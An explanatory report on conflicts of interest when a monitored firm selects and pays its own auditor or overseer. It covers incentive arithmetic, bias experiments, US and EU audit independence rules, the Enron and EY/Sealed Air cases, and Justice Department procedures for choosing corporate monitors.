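# Conflict-of-interest safeguards when the monitored party chooses its own auditor or overseer

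## How choosing your own overseer creates a conflict, and three ways to prevent it

Many laws, legal settlements and voluntary schemes require a firm to let an outsider check its conduct. An accountant audits a company's books, a monitor watches a company that has settled a criminal case, an environmental auditor measures a factory's chimney emissions, and an evaluator tests an AI model before its developer releases it. In many of these arrangements, the firm finds, hires and pays the outsider. United States law, for example, requires every publicly traded company to hire and pay independent auditors to examine its financial reports. In this report, the "monitored party" is the firm or developer under examination, and the "overseer" is the outside auditor, monitor, assessor or evaluator.

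The overseer must report honestly to people who did not hire it, such as investors, regulators or the factory's neighbours, but its income comes from the monitored party. This is a conflict of interest even if the overseer never gives way to it. Regulators have mostly responded in one of three ways: barring overseers who have certain ties to the firm, requiring promises for each appointment, or drawing up a list of approved overseers from which appointments must be made. How well each method works depends on which part of the firm's influence over the overseer it reduces.

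### Five powers over an overseer

A firm that chooses its own auditor usually also pays the auditor, can dismiss it, sets the scope of its work, and sees its report first.

A firm that selects its own overseer can look for one with a reputation for leniency. The form of the overseer's pay matters as well as the amount. The crudest form is a contingent fee, which depends on what the overseer finds, but the prospect of other paid work can have a similar influence, as with the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, cites a study in which private emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell other services to car owners were more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions standard. The firm can also dismiss the overseer by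 declining to renew its contract, which requires no stated reason and attracts little notice.

Control over an audit's scope and first access to its results are easier to overlook, but two vendors of AI hiring software show how much they can matter. Pymetrics's auditors let the company help frame the questions they would ask. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the audit's scope, routed public statements about it through its own public relations channels, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Under the same terms, even an auditor with no financial interest in either company would have told the public no more. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be functionally the same as a company auditing itself when the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences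 afterwards.

### Deliberate leniency

Auditor shopping means choosing or replacing an overseer to get a more favourable report. Both clients and auditors contribute to it. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) review research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason not to write one. They also describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a cheap first audit in the hope of higher fees or consulting work later, and cite some evidence that it makes auditors more willing to go along with the client.

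The pattern is easiest to see where there are many customers and the test is simple. In studies collected by Raji and colleagues, car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones and tended not to return to a station that had failed their car. Stations therefore have to be lenient to attract customers. Raji and colleagues report similar dynamics in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and company audits. For company audits, however, Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their 2006 review that only indirect evidence links the client's power to hire and fire auditors with worse audits.

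Concern for reputation, the standard answer to this conflict, does not always keep overseers honest. An audit firm with hundreds of clients has little to gain from covering for one of them and a great deal to lose if the cover-up becomes public. But *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes three limits on this incentive. Outsiders often cannot tell, even afterwards, that the overseer failed. One client's fees can matter more to the firm than its broader reputation. And a firm, or a person inside it, may rationally advertise a willingness to accommodate management. The last limit applies even at very large firms, because a partner's career may depend on a handful of accounts when the firm's survival does not.

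In a hypothetical example of these pressures, an auditor earns 100 a year from a client and expects five more years of renewals, worth 500. It then finds a serious fault in the accounts. If it reports the fault, the client will replace it and it will lose the 500. If it hides the fault, it has a 5% chance of being caught and penalized 2,000, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is 400 less than the cost of reporting.

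In general, an auditor who cares only about money reports the fault when *d* × *P* is greater than *q* × *R*. *d* is the chance of detection, *P* is the penalty, *R* is the value of future renewals, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing those renewals. The example begins with *q* at 100%. Changing one thing at a time gives the following results.

| Change (all figures invented) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
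|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | Hide |
| A public fund pays the fee, but the client still selects and renews | 500 | 100 | Hide |
| The client also buys consulting worth 200 a year | 1,500 | 100 | Hide |
| Only one renewal remains | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| An authority draws each year's auditor by lot | 0 | 100 | Report |
| Detection rises to 30% | 500 | 600 | Report |
| The penalty rises to 12,000 | 500 | 600 | Report |

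Paying the auditor from a public fund does not remove the conflict by itself. The auditor still stands to lose 500 if the client can direct the next five payments to another auditor. Changing who pays works only if it also stops this year's findings from affecting next year's income, for instance through a fixed term that the client can neither end early nor extend. Changing who selects the auditor can work even if the client keeps some influence over the choice. If an honest report raised the chance of losing the client by less than 20 percentage points, reporting would be cheaper for the auditor than staying silent.

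If nothing else changes, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to reverse the decision. One way to raise it is a backcheck, in which someone independent repeats part of an overseer's work to test its accuracy. Raising the penalty alone would also work, but it would have to exceed 10,000, or a hundred years of fees from this client, and a small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying that much.

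The example overstates the auditor's incentive to keep quiet by counting the whole fee as profit. If the auditor made only 20 in profit on each 100 in fees, five renewals would be worth 100 and the opening case would be a tie. But the example may also understate that incentive, because people who must choose between a certain loss and a chance of a larger one tend to gamble. Moore and colleagues apply this finding from research on decisions under risk to auditors in their 2006 review. Losing a client is close to certain and immediate, while the penalty is distant and may never come. Real auditors might therefore keep quiet at detection rates well above 25%.

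### Bias without intent

That arithmetic assumes the auditor knows there is a fault. Some psychological research suggests that people who work for a client often fail to see a fault, or honestly judge it to be smaller than it is.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first studied 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five short accounting problems, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying in. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but it came from only a line of text about an imaginary employer, and the auditors had just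 signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which presumably put them on their guard.

Nobody paid those auditors to be accurate, so they may have been telling an imaginary client what it wanted to hear. To address that possibility, the researchers next put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company for sale, and the agents publicly advised their own side. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for landing within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. They now had nothing to gain from favouring anyone, but the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and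 the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had added about $0.9 million to their figure, and buyers' agents thought it had taken off about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates explain roughly $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In a further experiment with the same company and another 112 people, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

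The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of their side's result, and some depended on their principal to give them more business after the negotiation, which is close to an auditor's position. The type of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private valuations. This doesn't show that money is irrelevant, because each pay condition had only about nineteen agents and the sums were a few dollars. But even agents on a flat fee favored their own side, which suggests that taking a side was enough by itself to bias them.

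*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 business students received the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a road accident. Half were made plaintiffs and half defendants, and they were rewarded for guessing what a real judge had awarded based on the same papers. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than defendants', in a dispute over $100,000. When the researchers first asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to about $4,700. In the same team's earlier work, telling students about the bias had no effect. They expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

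The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated a related bargaining experiment from 1995. They found an effect in the same direction but substantially smaller, so small that one of their statistical tests favoured no effect. They still judged the replication a success.

Expert witnesses offer a closer parallel to overseers, since one side hires them to give an impartial opinion. Studies of real cases have found that experts' opinions favour the side that hired them, but, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, such data cannot show whether lawyers pick friendly experts or experts become friendly once hired. To separate these explanations, Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid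 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Predicting Sexual Crime* that the gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two scoring tools.

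In a more recent test, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) told 159 psychologists and psychology students that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them to assess a witness. Who hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found the witness, but those working for the defence gave more weight to the evidence against her statement than those working for the victim's side did. The researchers hoped a structured method for comparing rival explanations would correct this, but it had no significant effect.

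Together, the experiments make it likely that overseers favour whoever they think they work for, that they do so more when the standard is vague, and that trying to be fair does not reliably correct the bias. None of the experiments put anyone at risk of prosecution or of losing a licence, a limit Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge, so real penalties may make overseers more careful than a $3 bonus did. But a penalty for hiding faults does little to change the judgement of someone who sincerely sees none. Backchecks work better against sincere bias because a second measurement exposes honest errors as readily as dishonest ones.

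The problem gets worse over time. In their 2006 review, Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who allows a borderline practice one year, then excuses a slightly worse one the next year to avoid disowning the earlier decision. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping to conceal the whole series, without ever having chosen corruption over honesty, because each step only required defending the previous one.

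### Independence in fact and in appearance

Because bias can go unnoticed, audit law distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. An overseer is independent in fact when nothing except accuracy influences its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would believe that of it. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, adopted a test of appearance that an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge objectively and impartially.

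Regulators rely on appearance because they can observe an overseer's ties but not its state of mind. The overseer's own assurance is poor evidence, because the agents in the experiments estimated their own bias badly. An investigator will also rarely find a memo that proves intent, because when bias is unconscious, there is no intent to write down. The danger is that an overseer can look independent without being independent. Moore and colleagues complain that the accounting profession repeatedly answered scandals with changes that made auditors look more independent but left the client's power over them intact.

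### The case for letting the firm choose

The obvious remedy for this harm is to stop firms from choosing their own auditors. Raji and colleagues come close to recommending that for audits of AI systems. They see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Still, most audit systems leave some choice with the firm, and there are decent reasons for it.

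The people who know a field best often have ties to it, a dilemma researchers call the bias-expertise trade-off. A firm knows its own business and can look for an overseer who has worked on similar systems, while a public official who knows the firm less well may send a generalist. An auditor may need months just to understand how a large platform stores its data on housing advertisements. By then it understands the platform better than any newcomer would, but it has also grown familiar with the staff. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

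Letting a firm choose its own overseer can save time, because the firm can sign a contract in days, while an authority may have to run a tender and defend its choice against losing bidders. A company will also open its source code, personnel files or unreleased products more readily to someone it has picked and bound to secrecy. Researchers who arrive uninvited may face legal threats instead, as a New York University team did when Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a study of Facebook's advertising system.

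The argument from access seems the weakest of these, because a statute can compel access. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed outside AI gave the auditor some right to confidential information, including systems where a public agency does the inspecting. Expertise is harder to secure by law. If a new field has only a few dozen competent people, and nearly all of them have worked for or with the firms in question, a strict rule against ties could leave nobody able to do the job.

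### Three designs

**Categorical disqualification** is a fixed rule that bars anyone with a listed tie to the firm from serving as its overseer. Typical ties are owning the firm's shares, selling it other services, or having recently worked for it. A cooling-off period is a similar rule that bars the overseer and the monitored party from working for each other for a set time before or after an engagement. Anyone can check whether such rules are met without judging the overseer's character. The firm still chooses its overseer, but from a smaller pool. The rules can restrict pay by forbidding contingent fees or side work, but by themselves they don't limit the firm's power to dismiss the overseer, set the scope of the work, or see the report first. The auditor in the worked example could pass every such test and still stand to lose 500, because the conflict there comes from the audit fee itself.

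**An undertaking** is a promise by the overseer or the monitored party, made for one appointment, to disclose, avoid or end certain ties. An authority can make its approval of the appointment conditional on an undertaking, which gives it a veto over selection. Because the parties write the undertaking for the case at hand, it can cover any of the five powers. For example, the firm might promise not to dismiss the overseer without the authority's consent, or to let the report go to the firm and the authority on the same day. But an undertaking covers only what someone thought to write down, and someone has to enforce it. Promises only to disclose a tie look especially weak. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in research summarised by Decision Science News, found that disclosure can even increase bias, partly because advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel entitled to act on it.

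**A roster** is a list of approved overseers from which the firm, an authority or a lottery picks. Who picks matters more than the list itself. If the firm picks, it can still shop for a favorable overseer within the roster, although an authority that can remove names can counter the firm's threat of non-renewal with its own threat of removal. If the authority picks, the firm no longer controls the selection, but an overseer may learn to please the authority instead. With random assignment, neither the firm nor the overseer chooses the other, and holding a new draw for every term also removes the threat of non-renewal.

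Under a lottery, the firm still pays the overseer, sets the scope of the work and sees the findings first, unless the rules change those too. This is why a randomised trial among environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, changed who paid the auditors as well as who assigned them. A lottery also loses the firm's knowledge of who suits the work, so whoever compiles the roster has to supply it, either by admitting only overseers competent to examine any firm they might draw or by keeping separate lists for different kinds of work.

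## Company auditors: fixed lists of forbidden ties

US and EU laws on company audits rely mainly on lists of ties that automatically disqualify an auditor. A company chooses and pays its own audit firm, but it may not choose one that owns its shares, keeps its books or sells it certain kinds of advice. Much of the US list dates from the collapse of the energy company Enron.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

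In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered much more to the partners who worked on the account. In February 2001, a group of them discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They were concerned about its dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief, but noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Weeks later, Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

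Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies.

Before Enron fell, the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (November 2000) tightened the rules on auditors' investments, jobs and services. It still allowed audit firms to do a good deal of consulting and up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. Congress closed most of these gaps with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The profession had largely policed itself until the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms.

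### What US auditors may not do

SEC Rule 2-01, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), gives the detailed list. It restricts auditors' financial, employment and business ties, and the other services they may sell.

The financial restrictions are the strictest. The audit firm, the members of the audit team and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client, and most loans between them and the client are also banned. Nobody at the audit firm may sit on the client's board, and an auditor's close relative may not hold a job that influences the client's accounts. The firm may not go into business with the client, although it can buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. The rule also bans contingent fees, and audit partners may not earn bonuses for selling other services to companies they audit.

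Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling these services to audit clients:

- bookkeeping
- designing financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management and recruitment
- broking and investment advice
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

In most of these jobs, auditors would check their own work, make decisions for management or argue the client's case. The main exception is tax advice, which an auditor can still sell if the audit committee of the client's board approves it in advance.

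Two further rules limit familiarity between auditors and clients. The lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the client after five years and stay away for another five. Under a cooling-off rule, if a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's accounts, the firm generally cannot audit that client unless a year has passed between the person's last work on the audit and the start of the next one. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely. Deloitte, for example, has audited Procter & Gamble since 1890.

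Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from the executives who prepare the accounts and gave it to the audit committee, which must appoint, pay and oversee the firm. The committee's members must be directors who take no other fees from the company, so the choice still rests within the company. Enron had an audit committee too, chaired by a former accounting professor, so much depends on what such a committee knows.

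### The European rules

The EU went further in its 2014 Audit Regulation, which has applied to listed companies, banks and insurers since June 2016. The table compares the main rules of the regulation and its accompanying directive with the US rules.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | A list of banned services; tax advice needs the audit committee's approval | A longer list that includes most tax work, though member states may permit some of it |
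| Cap on fees for permitted services | None | 70% of the average audit fee over the past three years |
| Lead audit partner | Leaves after 5 years, for 5 years | Leaves after 7 years, for 3 years |
| Audit firm | No limit | Leaves after 10 years, for 4 years; member states may extend the limit to 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Move to a senior post at the client | 1 year for audit team members | 2 years for lead partners |
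| Selection | Audit committee | Shareholders vote on the board's proposal; for a new appointment, the audit committee must recommend at least two firms and state a preference |

Under the fee cap, a company whose audit has cost an average of €1 million a year can buy at most €700,000 of other services from the same firm in the following year. The cap limits how much consulting revenue an auditor could lose by being strict, but it does not limit the audit fee.

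Compulsory rotation does reduce the influence of the audit fee, but only late in the auditor's term. An auditor in its last permitted year has no renewal to lose, but in its second year it may still have eight years of fees ahead of it. EY's German firm approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Germany responded by abolishing the option to extend the ten-year limit.

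### Do the bans improve audits?

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they look for indirect signs. A common one is the size of a company's "discretionary accruals", the part of its reported profit that rests on management's estimates and is not explained by its sales and assets. Large discretionary accruals suggest that the auditor let managers shape the figures. Other studies count restatements (later corrections to the accounts) or check whether auditors warned that a failing company might not survive.

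In 2001, US companies first had to disclose what they paid their auditors. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined the first disclosures from about 3,000 companies. Companies that paid relatively more for non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, as one would expect if consulting fees made auditors lenient.

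A year later, *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) reached a different conclusion. It studied a similar number of companies from the same period but adjusted for each company's performance, because very good and very bad years can produce unusual accruals without any manipulation. After this adjustment, non-audit fees were no longer linked to accruals that raised profit, only to accruals that lowered it, which a company would have little reason to want from a compliant auditor. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined 1,158 financially distressed companies and found that auditors with larger non-audit fees were no less likely to issue a warning.

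In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz used unpublished fee data from large audit firms for 1995 to 2000. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for financial systems design or internal audit, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often, although purchases of some other, unspecified services were associated with more restatements.

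The effect of the fees is hard to separate in these studies from the effect of the kind of company that pays them. A company that is growing fast or buying rivals needs more advice, and its accounts are also harder to get right, so its errors may have nothing to do with a compromised auditor. An auditor who does the tax work may also learn things that improve the audit, which could hide a real loss of independence.

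Current fees may also be the wrong thing to measure, since an auditor can go easy on a client in the hope of future work. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found signs that before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits were weaker at clients likely to buy more services the next year. The pattern did not persist after the Act, which is some of the better evidence for the bans.

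Lennox (2016) tested a ban more directly in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* In the mid-2000s, the PCAOB barred auditors from selling certain tax services, and many companies bought far less tax work from their auditor. Lennox compared more affected companies with less affected ones and found no improvement in audit quality.

The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole is harder to isolate. Within about two years, the US banned the listed services, began public inspections, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and lost one of its five largest audit firms. Most of the changes applied to nearly every listed company, so there was no good comparison group. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the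 Act caused the improvement was weak.

Compulsory rotation has a longer record in Italy, where listed companies appointed auditors for three-year terms and had to change firms after nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors allowed less optimistic accounting in their last term, when they could no longer win renewal. This fits the theory that the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient, but it also fits the simpler explanation that auditors in their last term have had six years to learn the business.

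Changing firms also had drawbacks. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less, then more than recovered the discount in later years. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change. Spain had a rotation rule on its books until 1995, but Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, found no sign that it had made auditors more willing to warn about troubled companies.

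On this evidence, banning services probably has a small effect on the average audit, and rotation seems to replace some of the risk from familiarity with risk from inexperience. However, averages over thousands of companies are a poor guide to rare disasters. A ban that prevented one Enron every twenty years could be well worth having even if its effect didn't show up in any of these studies.

### How EY won the Sealed Air audit

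A list of forbidden ties can miss problems in how a company selects its auditor. In August 2021, for example, the SEC penalized EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, for the way it had won the audit of a large company in 2014. The SEC did not name the company, but Sealed Air (2021), a packaging manufacturer, identified itself. *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2021) details the SEC's findings, which EY neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

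Sealed Air had used the same audit firm for decades when its audit committee invited four firms, including the existing auditor, to compete for the work. The company's chief accounting officer ran much of the process. He had worked closely with an EY partner for eight years at two previous employers, and he began helping EY before the competition opened. He let EY draft parts of the invitation to bid, and he let it meet his finance staff at least a month before its rivals could. In an internal account of the win, EY later called this a "head start none of the other firms were given".

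Once the bids arrived, the officer sent EY the完整 proposals of all three competitors. He also showed EY the slides he was preparing for the audit committee and asked for talking points. EY supplied arguments against the existing auditor and in favour of itself. In the final round, he told EY to hold back its bid, then forwarded the existing auditor's revised offer seven minutes after receiving it. EY submitted its figure five days later. It was slightly higher once expenses were included, so he deleted the expenses from the summary he gave the committee, which made EY look cheaper.

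The audit committee knew none of this and chose EY unanimously. EY's partners described the win to the firm's leaders as a "$10 million a year annuity", and the firm collected more than $13 million from Sealed Air in 2015.

Throughout this period, EY had procedures for checking the family, employment, financial and other relationships that Rule 2-01 prohibits by name. The three partners involved repeatedly certified that they were independent. But Rule 2-01 does not list an old working friendship or reading a rival's bid, and EY had no guidance on staying independent while competing for an audit.

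The SEC relied instead on the rule's general standard, which depends on what a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude. That standard can cover conduct nobody thought to list, but only after someone discovers it. In May 2019, four and a half years after appointing EY, Sealed Air learned what had happened, and it dismissed the firm that August. The SEC's findings concern independence and the false claim of a "competitive search process", not errors in Sealed Air's accounts, so they are not evidence that the audits were bad.

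EY paid $10 million, less than its first-year fees from Sealed Air. Euronews (2021) reported that the three partners agreed to pay between $15,000 and $50,000 each and accepted temporary suspensions, while the former accounting officer agreed to pay $51,000. EY also promised to send the SEC's order to its audit staff and to conduct a yearly review of its policies on competing for audits.

### The client still hires and pays

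The main objection to the lists is that the auditor still depends on the client for next year's fee. Defenders reply that independent directors now control the appointment and that public inspectors check the auditor's work.

The Sealed Air case counts against the first half of that reply. The company's audit committee wanted a fair competition and had the legal power to run one, but it saw the bids through summaries written by an executive who had already picked the winner. One case does not show how common this is. In *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who said audit committees had become much more active and knowledgeable. But many also said management still strongly influenced decisions to hire and dismiss auditors. A committee of part-time directors will usually rely on the finance staff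 to report how the auditor is doing, and those staff have their own reasons to prefer a lenient auditor.

The evidence for public inspection is stronger. Some countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even when those firms audited companies listed in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection issued more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is still better than was possible in most of the fee studies.

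The PCAOB's inspections recheck auditors' work only to a limited extent, however. Inspectors review an audit firm's files and question its staff, but they don't audit the company again. They look at only a sample of audits, and their public reports do not name the companies audited. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

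Inspectors can have conflicts too. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so it could improve the files beforehand. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. Advance notice was enough to defeat the inspection, without anyone having to hide a fault in the accounts.

Inspection therefore raises the risk of being caught, but it doesn't stop the client from replacing a strict auditor. Each tie the lists ban also shrinks the pool of eligible firms. Large multinationals can realistically use only the four biggest audit firms, which also sell consulting. If two of them already provide banned services to a company and a third audits its main competitor, the company may have only one comfortable choice. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence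 Rules* (Soyoung Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, heard this complaint from an audit committee in 2026.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators last eased the independence rules in 2020, according to a summary by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Hohl is now reviewing them again, partly because private equity firms have been buying stakes in accounting firms. He denies that the SEC wants to weaken the rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that he plans to update the staff's published guidance, then work with the PCAOB to align its independence standards with the SEC's, and then possibly revise Rule 2-01 itself. No proposed rule would appear before 2027. "They don't need their own rules," he said of the PCAOB in Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

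Audit inspection has changed faster. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. That August, the PCAOB delayed QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' internal quality-control systems, by a year. *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms.

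The SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis chairman of the PCAOB in January 2026. He had spent forty years at EY, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). Sarbanes-Oxley also sets a fixed rule for this post, which bars accountants who have practised in the previous five years.

In September, the PCAOB (2026) relaxed QC 1000 before it had taken effect, removing a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 public companies bring in an outsider to help oversee their quality controls. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) explains that the board had concluded the requirement was harder and more expensive to meet than it had expected. The changes still needed SEC approval when the board adopted them, and the planned effective date was 15 December 2026.

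Another change makes it harder for outsiders to learn which audits went wrong. Since July 2026, PCAOB enforcement staff have generally recommended naming the audited company in a settlement only if the case concerns a deficient audit and either the company's problems are already public or another regulator is acting against it. Without the company's name, investors will find it harder to hold an auditor's past failures against it.

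In May 2026, the SEC also proposed letting many more companies go without an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls. The proposal would raise the threshold for the largest category of company from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

The biggest change may be to inspections, which the PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would focus on firms' quality-control systems, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Good systems could improve thousands of audits that inspectors never review. But a system can look thorough and still have a serious gap. In 2014, EY's system checked for the listed ties but gave staff no guidance on competing for an audit. The PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of these systems private while a firm addresses them, so the public might learn less unless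 the board changes how it reports.

Logothetis has said the new approach could lead to more inspections of individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), and Hohl thinks it may be tougher on firms. Thomson Reuters reported after the draft came out that nobody yet knew whether the number of inspections would rise or fall. Meanwhile, the SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Center for Audit Quality, 2026). In November, the PCAOB approved its five-year plan and a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

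## US corporate monitors: promises and approval case by case

When a company settles a criminal case with the US Department of Justice, it may have to hire a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks for a set period that the company is complying with the settlement. The monitor is often a lawyer, with a team of other lawyers, accountants and compliance specialists, and the company pays them all. Auditors are barred from a long list of ties to the companies they audit, but a monitor's independence depends mostly on written promises made for each appointment and on the department's power to reject candidates.

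A settlement can take several forms. In a guilty plea, a court convicts the company. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put it on hold, then drop it if the company keeps to the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Prosecutors have favoured the last two partly because a conviction can destroy a company and put thousands of innocent people out of work, as happened at Arthur Andersen.

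Craig Morford (2008), then acting Deputy Attorney General, the Justice Department's second-highest post, defined the monitor's job in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*. The monitor assesses whether the company is taking the steps it agreed to take to prevent a repeat of the crime. The monitor does not investigate the original crime or punish anyone, and is neither the company's lawyer nor the government's agent.

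Monitors have some protections that auditors lack. If the company rejects a monitor's recommendation, the government should hear about it and can count the refusal against the company. A monitor who discovers new misconduct by senior managers should normally report it to the government without telling the company, which reduces the company's control over who sees the findings first.

### How the department appoints a monitor

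The department's Criminal Division, which prosecutes foreign bribery and many large frauds, now follows a procedure set out in May 2025 by its head, Matthew Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. It has six steps:

1. Prosecutors get approval from their supervisors and the head of the division to require a monitor.
2. The company proposes three to five candidates, normally within 20 business days of signing the settlement, and names its favourite. It certifies that it will not employ or affiliate with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Each candidate certifies that they have no interest in the company and no relationship with it or its staff, and have not worked for it in the past two years.
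3. Prosecutors interview every candidate. They can reject any or all of them and ask for more names.
4. Prosecutors recommend one candidate to a committee of four officials, including an ethics officer, which votes.
5. The head of the division agrees or disagrees in writing but cannot choose or veto a candidate alone.
6. The Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision.

Many candidates are defence lawyers with other clients under investigation by the same prosecutors. They must tell those clients about the possible appointment and either obtain a waiver or stop representing them in those matters. The government lawyers who take part must also certify that they have followed federal rules on financial, personal and political conflicts.

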